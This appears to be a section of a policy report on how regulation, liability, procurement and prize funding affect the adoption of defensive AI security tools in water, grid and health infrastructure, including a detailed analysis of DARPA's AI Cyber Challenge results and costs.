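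By November the centre was providing free help in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), but only about 0.2 per cent of small systems, or more than 100, had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). Some of those may not have had any monitoring yet. Reaching 100 utilities in under four months is a reasonable start, but at that pace the centre would need more than a century to reach every small system.

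The centre is also working with Vanderbilt University on what could become a narrow defensive AI tool. The researchers plan to build "digital twins" (software copies) of a few real water systems and have attacking and defending AI agents compete inside them. This would give those utilities the test copy they lack. The researchers hope to deploy the defending agents nationwide, but an agent trained on one plant's equipment may perform badly at another.

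Project Watershed 250 has more powerful backers. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director started it, Texas Cyber Command runs it, and 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and the industrial security firm Dragos, provide services. These include free AI tools and red teaming, according to *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses* (Abdullahi, 2026). In *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot*, Texas Cyber Command also promises hands-on help with repairs, which a utility with one technician needs most. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants, but the launch announcement didn't specify how many would take part, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*.

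Even the length of the pilot is uncertain. Axios and Abdullahi say six months, but MeriTalk's *ONCD Plans to Expand Project Watershed 250 to Other Sectors* quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, calling it a 60-day pilot. He said his office would find out what had worked and expand that. The White House launched Project Lifeline 250, the hospital version, 56 days after Watershed began, so on either timeline it chose to copy the model before the pilot could have produced final results.

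MeriTalk's *ONCD Launches 6-Month Rural Hospital Cyber Pilot in South Carolina* describes Lifeline's plans for network defences, backup technology and a search for high-risk devices in critical care. The search could give hospitals part of the inventory they lack. After the six months, someone will have to keep that inventory current and pay for any tools that are no longer free. Experts foresaw the same difficulty with the Google and Microsoft offer in 2024.

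None of the three programmes has yet shown that it makes a hospital or utility safer. For the water programmes, useful evidence would include how many days a patch takes to install, how many controllers attackers can still reach from the internet, and how many utilities still use the tools a year later. Hospitals can test backup technology without waiting for an attack. In one simulation that Montana Public Radio describes, a trainee doctor was treating a stroke and a heart attack when his computer and some of the monitoring software stopped working. A hospital in South Carolina could run the same exercise before and after it receives the new equipment, and measure how long its staff take to treat the patients.

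## How do procurement, certification and liability rules affect adoption?

A hospital with enough money and staff may still refuse to use an AI tool on its equipment because it isn't sure what regulators allow or who will pay if the tool hurts a patient. Rules on testing and approval exist because bad software hurts people. Some of these rules slow defensive tools, but others require companies to patch their software, and one of the most feared prohibitions mostly doesn't exist.

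### Medical devices and patient data

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2017 guidance on software changes, a medical device manufacturer doesn't need a new clearance for a change that only strengthens security and has no other effect on the device. The manufacturer tests the change, records its reasoning and ships the update. FDA has published a fact sheet to correct the mistaken belief that it must approve a device again after every patch.

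The words "no other effect" limit which updates can skip FDA review. The manufacturer of the hospital scan viewer can release an update after its own tests if it only adds the missing caption check, but may have to apply to FDA and wait if the update also changes how the viewer measures tumours. Bundling security fixes with new features can therefore delay the fixes. When a change does need review, the paperwork depends on its type. FDA's *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance*, a 2024 draft, separates changes that may affect security, such as a new network connection, from those that probably won't.

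Congress has also made patching a condition of selling new devices. Before 2022, FDA had no explicit legal power over device cybersecurity and had to argue that security was part of safety, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA drafts ‘select updates’ to guidance on medical device cybersecurity*. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gave it that power. It applies to manufacturers seeking to sell a "cyber device", roughly one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. They must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities after the sale, supply patches on a regular cycle, and fix critical flaws as soon as possible. They must also list the device's software components, which would let the hospital technician check whether her viewer contains the image library. FDA (2026) issued the current guidance on these duties in February.

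Old machines benefit much less. Section 524B doesn't apply to applications that FDA received before 29 March 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A scanner from 2015 usually comes under the section only if its manufacturer changes it enough to need a new application.

These rules bind manufacturers rather than hospitals. The technician usually can't patch the viewer herself because she doesn't have its source code and the manufacturer may refuse to support an altered machine. An AI tool that drafts patches is therefore much more useful to the manufacturer than to her.

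The Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to assess the risks to patient data and take reasonable steps to reduce them, but it doesn't set a deadline for installing patches. In January 2025 the health department proposed a limit of 15 days for critical patches. HIPAA also affects who can sell to hospitals, because a company whose monitoring tool handles patient data has to sign a contract that makes it responsible for protecting the data. A large supplier has a standard contract ready, whereas a start-up may need months of legal work for its first hospital.

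### The grid's patching cycle

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the CIP security standards for the high-voltage grid, and federal regulators make them binding. A covered power company must check at least once every 35 days whether newly released security patches apply to its equipment. It then has another 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in the meantime.

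If a manufacturer releases a patch the day after one of these checks, the company can wait about 70 days before acting on it, and can delay installation further under a plan. That is slow when attackers need only hours to turn a patch into an exploit. But the standard sets maximum times, so a company with an AI tool that matches patches to its inventory every night can move faster. It still has to check that each change leaves its security controls working and, at the most important sites, test the change on a separate system first where it can.

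The patching cycle covers systems that NERC classes as having a high or medium impact on the grid. Most local distribution networks and many small power stations are outside it.

NERC's standards are a bigger obstacle for tools that run on somebody else's computers. They assume that a power company can show which machine a system runs on, where that machine is and who has access to it. Many of these requirements also apply to systems that monitor access to a protected network. A cloud provider that spreads work across thousands of interchangeable servers can't easily produce this evidence. Revisions that took effect in January 2024 made it easier to store sensitive grid information in the cloud, but storing information is much simpler than running a monitoring system there. A grid monitor that depends on a cloud company's general model is therefore harder to get approved than one that runs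 an open-weight model on a server in the control building.

NERC has also created a market for these monitors. In June 2025, federal regulators approved its CIP-015 standard, which requires companies to watch traffic inside their protected networks for unusual activity. It takes effect for control centres in 2028 and for other covered sites in 2030. Companies can comply without AI, but firms that build grid monitors now know roughly who will need them and when.

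### Selling to government

Companies that want to sell cloud services to US federal agencies must go through FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme. For years, a company usually had to find an agency willing to sponsor it, write hundreds of pages about its security and pay an outside assessor. The process often took more than a year, which is hard for a small firm with one product and no federal sales to survive.

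In March 2025 the programme announced a faster route called FedRAMP 20x. Automated checks replace much of the written description, and companies can apply without a sponsor. That August, FedRAMP also began to prioritise AI services, specifically conversational tools for everyday office work. This helps companies that sell general models more than makers of network monitors.

FedRAMP approval shows that a service protects the government's data, but not how well it catches attackers, so an agency choosing between two approved monitoring services still has to judge their quality.

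Price may soon affect adoption more than approval does. Federal agencies have relied on trials and introductory discounts from AI companies. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) expects federal AI use to slow over the next eight to ten months as these offers end. Many AI companies charge by the amount of data a model processes. This is a problem for a monitor that has to read network traffic all day, especially since an attacker could raise the bill by generating more traffic. A fixed-price contract would move that risk to the supplier.

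### Europe's product rules

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected equipment sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

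The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they have to tell its maintainers and share any fix they have developed. The Act would cover the pumping station's display, but medical devices have their own EU rules, and the Act's main duties don't apply to volunteers who don't sell their software.

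Five years of compulsory updates should increase demand for tools that find flaws and draft patches. The Act bans known vulnerabilities and also requires regular security tests, so failing to look for flaws is a poor defence. The image library's volunteers could gain patches from companies that use their code, but hundreds of manufacturers could also send them the same vulnerability report.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can also be liable for harm caused by their failure to provide a security update. The directive compensates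 individuals for injury, damaged private property and lost personal data, so a hospital can't use it to recover lost revenue.

### When an AI-written patch stops a pump

A hypothetical infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, is missing a length check, as the image library was. Its manufacturer asks an AI tool for a patch, tests the result and sends the update to hospitals. The patch rejects any drug record longer than 256 characters. One hospital's record for a heart drug is longer than that, so a pump there stops when it reloads its records during an infusion. The patient is injured before a nurse can replace the pump.

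The device maker is the easiest target for a lawsuit because it chose the tool, approved the patch and sold the pump. In the US, the patient could argue that the patched pump was defective or that the maker should have tested it with longer records. Makers of the highest-risk devices, which FDA approves individually, have strong protection from such claims under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Infusion pumps generally reach the market by an easier route that gives much weaker protection. Although the maker can release the patch without an FDA review, it can still be sued over the result.

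The tool maker is further from the patient and would argue that the device maker had the final say. US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. The tool maker's contract probably limits what the device maker can recover from it, but such limits may not always hold. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, Delta Air Lines sued, and a Georgia judge allowed its claim of gross negligence to proceed. In Europe, the tool maker could be liable as the producer of a defective component, but courts haven't settled whether a company "produced" a patch that its tool drafted and another company approved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call assigning liability for AI agents an open challenge for policymakers.

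The hospital has a good defence if it followed the maker's instructions and its staff responded quickly to the alarm. Its defence is weaker if it updated every pump at once without testing the update on one first, or if it had no spare pump. Its legal risk is greatest if it let its own AI agent alter the pump without the maker's involvement, because under the European directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can take on the maker's liability.

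Now suppose nobody patches the pump and an attacker stops it, causing the patient the same injury. The patient has to show that an attack caused the failure and that the device maker or hospital should have prevented it. Both will blame the attacker, whom the police may never find. A US court may still hold the device maker liable if it knew about the flaw and could foresee the attack, particularly if section 524B required it to supply a patch. The European directive makes the claim easier, because a missing update can count as a defect and the attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient.

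A device maker can have a reason to delay a patch if it is more likely to be held liable for injuries caused by a bad patch than for those caused by an open flaw. Suppose an injury costs $2 million, the patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, and leaving the flaw open for a year has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected harm is $200 with the patch and $2,000 without it. If patients win 80 per cent of cases about bad patches but only 5 per cent of those about open flaws, the maker expects to pay $160 if it patches and $100 if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore cheaper for the maker, even though the expected harm is ten times as high.

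With these figures, the maker would prefer to patch once patients won more than 8 per cent of the cases about unpatched flaws. Raising that share seems better than protecting makers from claims about bad patches, because makers would still have a reason to test their patches carefully. The same reasoning applies whether a person or an AI writes the patch, except that a faster tool produces more patches to test.

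### Do missing standards hold defenders back?

Bengio and colleagues also argue that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there are no standard methods for checking the tools' quality, while attackers face no such constraint. If so, developing standard quality tests could increase adoption more than improving the tools would.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which draws on a meeting of specialists from government, industry and universities, says there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes the most advanced AI tools as unreliable, hard to validate and hard to embed safely in working systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption.

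These are informed opinions, but none is backed by a count of hospitals or utilities that turned down a tool because no standard existed. GAO's experts also blamed cost, a shortage of AI skills and the difficulty of connecting new tools to old systems. A water plant with one technician would still have those problems even if a standard were published.

Some of the distrust may also be justified. Bengio and colleagues report that no combination of methods yet provides the reliability that critical sectors need. If a particular patching tool still lacks that reliability, testing it against a good standard would show that the hospital was right to refuse it.

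Attackers don't need anyone's approval, but they do need tools that work, and some test them carefully. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. Still, attackers can tolerate more failures than defenders can. An attacker whose tool works on 1 target in 50 can try 500 and expect to break into ten, whereas a hospital can't use a patching tool that breaks 1 pump in 50.

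The argument is strongest for tools that act on live equipment. A scanner that searches a copy of the code can be wrong quite often without endangering anyone, although its mistakes take up maintainers' time. GAO's policy options reflect this difference. They include requiring a person to authorise consequential actions, keeping a predictable, rule-based system in reserve, and barring autonomous AI from consequential functions until it is certified. Without an agreed way to certify such tools, the last option would in effect ban them from those functions indefinitely.

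Testing is also a lot of work for one buyer. If a tool breaks a share p of the devices it patches, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without breaking any is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a hospital to be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, the tool has to pass about 3,000 trials in a row. No small hospital can run that many, but 100 hospitals could run 30 each and share the results. They would need to test different pumps and settings, since 3,000 trials on one model would not reveal a problem with another. GAO suggests expanding AI testing environments, which would spread the cost similarly. Shared tests also keep the protection that certification is supposed to provide, so they seem the most useful remedy for missing standards.

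### Safe harbours, insurers and mandates

A safe harbour protects an organisation from some legal penalties if it meets a stated standard. Ohio's 2018 safe harbour gives companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. A 2021 change to federal law requires the health department to consider a hospital's recent security practices when it sets HIPAA penalties. Neither law would protect an organisation from a claim by a patient who was harmed when a medical pump stopped.

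A safe harbour for automated patches could require the device maker to test each patch, release it to a few hospitals first and provide a way to undo it. This would encourage cautious companies to use AI tools, but patients injured by a patch would bear their own losses unless they had another source of compensation, such as an industry fund.

FDA already offers a less drastic option, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. Pure security patches rarely need review anyway, so the plans matter most for devices whose AI models the manufacturer wants to retrain. Patients lose little protection because FDA still examines the testing method in advance.

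Insurers can require security measures without a new law. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require two-factor authentication and secure backups. They can also enforce these terms. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy, saying the customer had misstated its use of two-factor authentication, and the customer soon agreed to give up the policy. But insurers favour measures with a record of reducing claims, which a new AI tool doesn't have. They also can't impose requirements on a utility that can't afford cover.

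Direct mandates have been better at creating demand. CIP-015 gives makers of grid monitors future customers, and section 524B does the same for companies that help device makers list their software components. In June 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to prioritise patches by risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The order favours tools that can rank a long list of flaws.

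A mandate guarantees purchases, but buyers who only want to pass an audit will choose the cheapest product that passes. An unfunded mandate could also force a utility that is already short of money to give up something more useful. CIP-015 would be more convincing evidence for mandates if regulators planted harmless test intrusions in the monitored networks and published the share that companies detected.

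### Legal protection for sharing warnings

When a company warns others about an attack, regulators and lawyers for the people it failed to protect may use the warning as evidence against it. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the agency CISA) reduces this risk by protecting companies from lawsuits over threat information they share under its terms. It also provides an antitrust exemption and keeps commercial information confidential, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. The law matters to companies that run AI monitors because it also authorises network monitoring and defensive measures, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

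Congress has renewed the cyber information-sharing law only for short periods. The law lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. In February Congress renewed it until 30 September 2026 and backdated the renewal to cover companies that had shared information during the gaps, though they couldn't have known at the time that they would be covered. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. As of 23 November, the protections were still due to end in December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

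A longer renewal has support from both parties. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, as the main obstacle because he wants the renewal to address free speech concerns. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the defence bill is in doubt after the midterm elections.

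It's less clear how much a lapse matters. Industry groups told Congress that a lapse would put Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI, fundamentally at risk. But Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, noted that expiry wouldn't necessarily stop companies from sharing, and that information already shared would stay protected. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* concluded that the 2025 lapse had little effect on sharing, though it gave no figures. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law soon. A permanent expiry could have a much larger effect, especially on new members of a sharing scheme, whose lawyers have to approve participation from scratch.

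A federal rule that will probably take effect in early 2027 will require companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The rule exempts many small businesses. It also applies only after an attack has done substantial damage, so CISA will still depend on voluntary sharing for warnings about flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

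## Can prizes and advance market commitments pay for defensive tools?

Rules can give toolmakers customers, but they don't pay toolmakers for protecting people who will never buy the tool. A government or charity can fund that protection with a grant, which pays a team in advance to do the work. It can also offer an inducement prize, which is money promised to whoever meets a stated technical goal. Or it can make an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to pay a set price for a product that doesn't yet exist, if the product meets a standard and users want it.

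The choice between a grant and a prize depends partly on who should lose money if the tool doesn't work. Suppose a patching tool would cost $800,000 to develop. If the sponsor gives a grant and the project fails, the sponsor loses $800,000. If it offers a $4 million prize instead, the developer takes that loss. A team that thinks it has a one in four chance of winning expects $1 million on average, so it should enter if it can fund the work. But many university groups and small companies can't raise $800,000 up front.

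Prizes work best when the sponsor can describe success precisely but doesn't know who can achieve it. A sponsor can count how many planted flaws each system repairs, for example, so it doesn't have to guess which applicant is best. Grants are better for maintaining a software library, because nobody could write such a test for work that includes answering reports and deciding which to reject. Prizes also encourage duplication, since ten teams may each spend $800,000 so that one can win. That is wasteful if they all build the same thing, but worthwhile if nobody knows which approach will work.

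A team can win an ordinary prize with a tool that nobody ever uses. An advance market commitment pays only when customers take the product, so the developer has a reason to make it easy to install. But the developer then risks low demand as well as technical failure, and has to trust the sponsor to pay years later. The sponsor also needs something it can easily count, such as vaccine doses, but it is hard to count the attacks that a grid monitor prevented.

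### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is the largest recent attempt to use prizes to fund narrow defensive AI tools. It ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, joined in 2024 and committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the tools into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

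Much of the prize money was more like a grant. DARPA had planned to fund small businesses through a federal research programme, but replaced that plan with awards of $1 million each (DARPA, 2023). Seven companies received them in March 2024, before their systems had competed. After a semifinal that August, DARPA awarded $2 million to each of the top seven teams, which then had a year to improve their systems. Only the last $8.5 million depended on the final, so DARPA had already committed 71 per cent of the money by then. The early money helped teams that couldn't have worked for two years on the chance of a prize.

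Teams had to agree to publish their systems as open-source software to accept the semifinal prize (DARPA, 2024). That condition deals with part of the public-goods problem, because winners could not stop others from using what the government had paid for.

The final took place in the summer of 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on the teams' code, the organisers' records and discussions with every finalist. Some of the researchers who wrote it had competed, including members of the winning team. Each system ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for general models.

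The organisers took real open-source programs written in C and Java and planted 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of these flaws specially, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. In some challenges a system had to search a whole program, and in others it only had to check a recent change. It could earn points in four ways:

- up to 2 points for a proof, meaning an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program
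- up to 6 points for a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working
- up to 1 point for judging whether another tool's warning is correct
- up to 7 points for correctly linking the proof, patch and warning that concern the same flaw

DARPA (2025) chose to value a patch at three times a proof, which makes sense when maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Faster work also earned more. The organisers multiplied the points for proofs, patches and judgements by

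0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

If a system had 12 hours, proved the caption flaw existed after three and patched it after six, it would get 1.75 points for the proof and 4.5 for the patch. Correctly linking the two would add half their sum, 3.125 points, for a total of 9.375. A wrong link would subtract 3.125 instead, because it would waste a maintainer's time.

The organisers then reduced each challenge's total for inaccurate submissions. If r is the share that were accurate, the multiplier was

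1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team with 90 per cent accuracy lost almost none of its points. A team with 50 per cent accuracy lost about 6 per cent, and a team with 40 per cent accuracy lost about 13 per cent. The organisers wanted to discourage guessing without punishing teams for trying new methods.

### Seven systems and what separated them

All seven finalists used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. They combined it in different ways with general models that could read the code. To write a patch, a typical system gave a model the crash report and the relevant code, and let the model try again if the patched program still crashed or failed its usual tests.

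| Team | Approach | Score | Computing and model costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many methods at once, with eight patching agents | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Small, well-defined subtasks and mid-range models | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | Autonomous agents working from suspected flaws | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate model strategies in simple scripts | 153.7 | $75,400 |
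| Shellphish | 53 components covering the widest range of methods | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mainly fuzzing and conventional code analysis | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Several models sharing fuzzing, analysis and patching | 9.6 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43.

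Sources give different success rates for the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge because the organisers later changed their count of the planted flaws. Programme manager Andrew Carney reported at the awards that the systems had found 54 of 70 flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), as recorded in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* repeated those percentages. The organisers later decided that there had been only 63 planted flaws, which raises the rates to 86 and 68 per cent. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected numbers, but in one place describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws the teams identified, when it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80 per cent of the 54 flaws they found.

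In the semifinal, the systems had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. Some of the improvement surely was progress in the technology, which is how DARPA presents it, but the final also used different programs and flaws, the teams had much larger budgets, and general models had improved over the year. The semifinal had also required a team to prove a flaw existed before it could get credit for patching it, which held back systems better at repair than discovery. We can't tell from the two results how much the prize money contributed.

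The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, one of which maintainers had independently found and fixed. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, so the total depends on when and how the flaws are counted.

#### Reliability beat ingenuity

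Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, but much of its lead came from keeping its system running. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but the records show no activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third of the final's seven phases, or from Theori's after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug found many flaws but scored badly on patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them.

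Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before accuracy penalties, but the penalties reduced its score by 16.3 points. It lost second place to Trail of Bits by 8.7 points and won $1.5 million less.

Zhang and colleagues also tried simple methods on the same flaws under laboratory conditions. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general coding agent, patched 33 when given a proof of each flaw. They conclude that a system that reliably applied such basic methods would have finished in the top three. The finalists' more elaborate methods did find 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, often by working out complicated rules about which inputs a program would accept.

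DARPA wanted advanced research, but its contest heavily rewarded engineering that kept a system running for six days. I wouldn't call this a distortion, because a hospital or maintainer needs that reliability too. However, the scores are a poor guide to which team had the best ideas.

The patches were difficult to check. In the laboratory tests, 38 per cent of Claude Code's patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong, as were 46 per cent of those from a simple specialised agent. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Reviewers needed two person-weeks to find these errors. The contest's organisers also checked submitted patches by hand, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

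#### What does $152 buy?

DARPA's most quoted result is an average cost of about $152 per task, which DARPA compares with bug bounties of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define a completed task as a proof, a patch, an assessment of a warning or a bundle of linked findings, so $152 isn't the cost of repairing a flaw.

The figure of $152 per task is also hard to reconcile with the total. Carney put spending on computing and models at $359,000, enough for about 2,360 tasks at that price. Seven teams couldn't have completed that many different tasks even if each had proved, patched and linked every planted or real flaw and judged every warning. Perhaps the calculation counts repeated proofs of the same flaw or leaves out some of the spending.

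A more useful figure is the cost per patched flaw. Trail of Bits (2025) spent $39,600 and patched 19 flaws, or about $2,100 each. That is still cheap, but it excludes two years of development and maintainers' work reviewing the patches.

### After the contest

The seven finalists published their systems, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them largely unusable by anyone except the teams that had built them. Most depended on the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines. Each team had also built its system as a single unit, so nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching tool.

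Every team had also built its own version of the same supporting software, such as the code that tracks spending on models. Prizes tend to cause this duplication because rivals have little reason to share such work during a contest. Users would have benefited from a common design.

"Largely unusable" is a little too strong for some of the systems. Trail of Bits released a version of its tool, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop, and two other teams released standalone versions. Chin and colleagues built a common framework for running the systems locally and moved Team Atlanta's system into it. They then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them severe. So the technology worked outside the contest, but only after more engineering.

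DARPA and ARPA-H had anticipated part of this problem, and at the final they announced another $1.4 million for teams that used their technology in important software. Axios reported that the agencies would release the money in steps as teams demonstrated real-world use. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project.

By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database software SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA had paid out $830,000, or exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, which suggests that the limit may have applied to each flaw rather than each project. The teams found more than four times as many real flaws as DARPA had counted in the final, and the bonus cost less than a tenth of the final's prizes. The teams already had working systems by then,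 so this doesn't show that DARPA could have skipped the larger prizes.

With $570,000 left, a shortage of prize money can't explain why the teams didn't do more. They may have had too little time, or $10,000 may not have covered the work of finding a flaw and persuading a maintainer to accept a fix. Other groups might have used the remaining money, but only the seven finalists could claim it.

Getting the tools into hospitals and utilities has been slower. Theori sells its system commercially, but by spring 2026 it had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some organisations didn't understand how the tool would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others wanted it but couldn't get permission, which he considered the biggest limitation. A larger prize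 for the developer wouldn't remove any of these obstacles.

The most successful infrastructure project so far is a partnership between Trail of Bits and the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities, but gives no number. The company had to build an entirely new system for the work because device software usually comes as binary code, the ones and zeros that the machine runs, whereas the contest had supplied readable source code.

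The contest also rewarded only a small part of remediation. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said at the awards that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. If he was right, even an instant patch would barely shorten the delay in health care.

DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, was further from practical use. Its systems attacked and defended programs written for the event, which ran on a special operating system. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won. Defense Daily's *DARPA Announces Preliminary Winner Of Automated Cyber Defense Exercise* lists prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 for the top three. ForAllSecure went on to sell Mayhem as a product, but it took nearly a decade and a new kind of AI before DARPA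 held a similar contest on real software. Using real programs in the AI Cyber Challenge was a clear improvement because the systems could find flaws that mattered outside the contest while they were still competing.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies had little reason to supply poor countries, whose governments couldn't pay much. Companies also feared that once they had built a factory, a large buyer would push the price down to barely more than the cost of making each dose. So in 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion through Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for low-income countries.

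The terms rewarded companies for supplying doses. Each participating company had to offer its vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors' fund added another $3.50 to the price of the early doses. The company's share of the fund depended on how much it agreed to supply towards a target of 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the target, could receive $225 million. That was enough to top up about 64 million doses, roughly the first fifth of what it would supply over the decade. The higher early price helped the company recover the cost of its factory, and the ceiling limited what buyers paid afterwards.

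Three companies eventually took part. In a 2020 review, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would have received a vaccine without the commitment. To estimate the commitment's effect, the economists compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which had no such commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the global rate nearly five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. This is reasonable evidence that the commitment sped up distribution, although the two vaccines also differed in other ways.

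There is much less evidence that it sped up development. GSK and Pfizer, the first two companies to join, already had their vaccines in late-stage trials when donors announced the plan in 2007. European regulators approved GSK's vaccine in March 2009, three months before the commitment took legal effect. Critics such as the health policy researcher Donald Light and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that donors were overpaying large companies for vaccines the companies had developed anyway for rich countries.

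The commitment is more likely to have encouraged development of the third vaccine. The Serum Institute of India won World Health Organization approval for it in late 2019 and offered it at $2 a dose. The institute may have worked on the vaccine partly because it expected a large, reliable market. But it also had help from a non-profit organisation with money from the Gates Foundation, so we can't separate the effect of the commitment from that of the grants.

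Supporters can fairly reply that the donors chose a nearly finished vaccine because they mainly wanted to get it to children. The evidence therefore supports using commitments to increase the supply of nearly finished products, but it is little help in judging whether a similar promise would produce something nobody yet knows how to make. Software-patching tools are now in roughly the same position as the vaccines were in 2009, because working versions exist but few hospitals and utilities use them.

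### Paying for installed fixes

A commitment for patching tools could pay for fixes that are running on machines. Suppose a sponsor promises $1,000 for each verified, installed fix, up to 10,000 fixes. A developer would have to spend $4 million to prepare its tool and another $200 on each fix. It earns $800 per fix after that cost, so it breaks even at

$4,000,000 / ($1,000 − $200) = 5,000 fixes

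If the developer reaches the limit of 10,000 installations, the sponsor pays $10 million and the developer makes a profit of $4 million. If it completes only 3,000, it loses $1.6 million. If the tool never works, the developer loses $4 million and the sponsor pays nothing.

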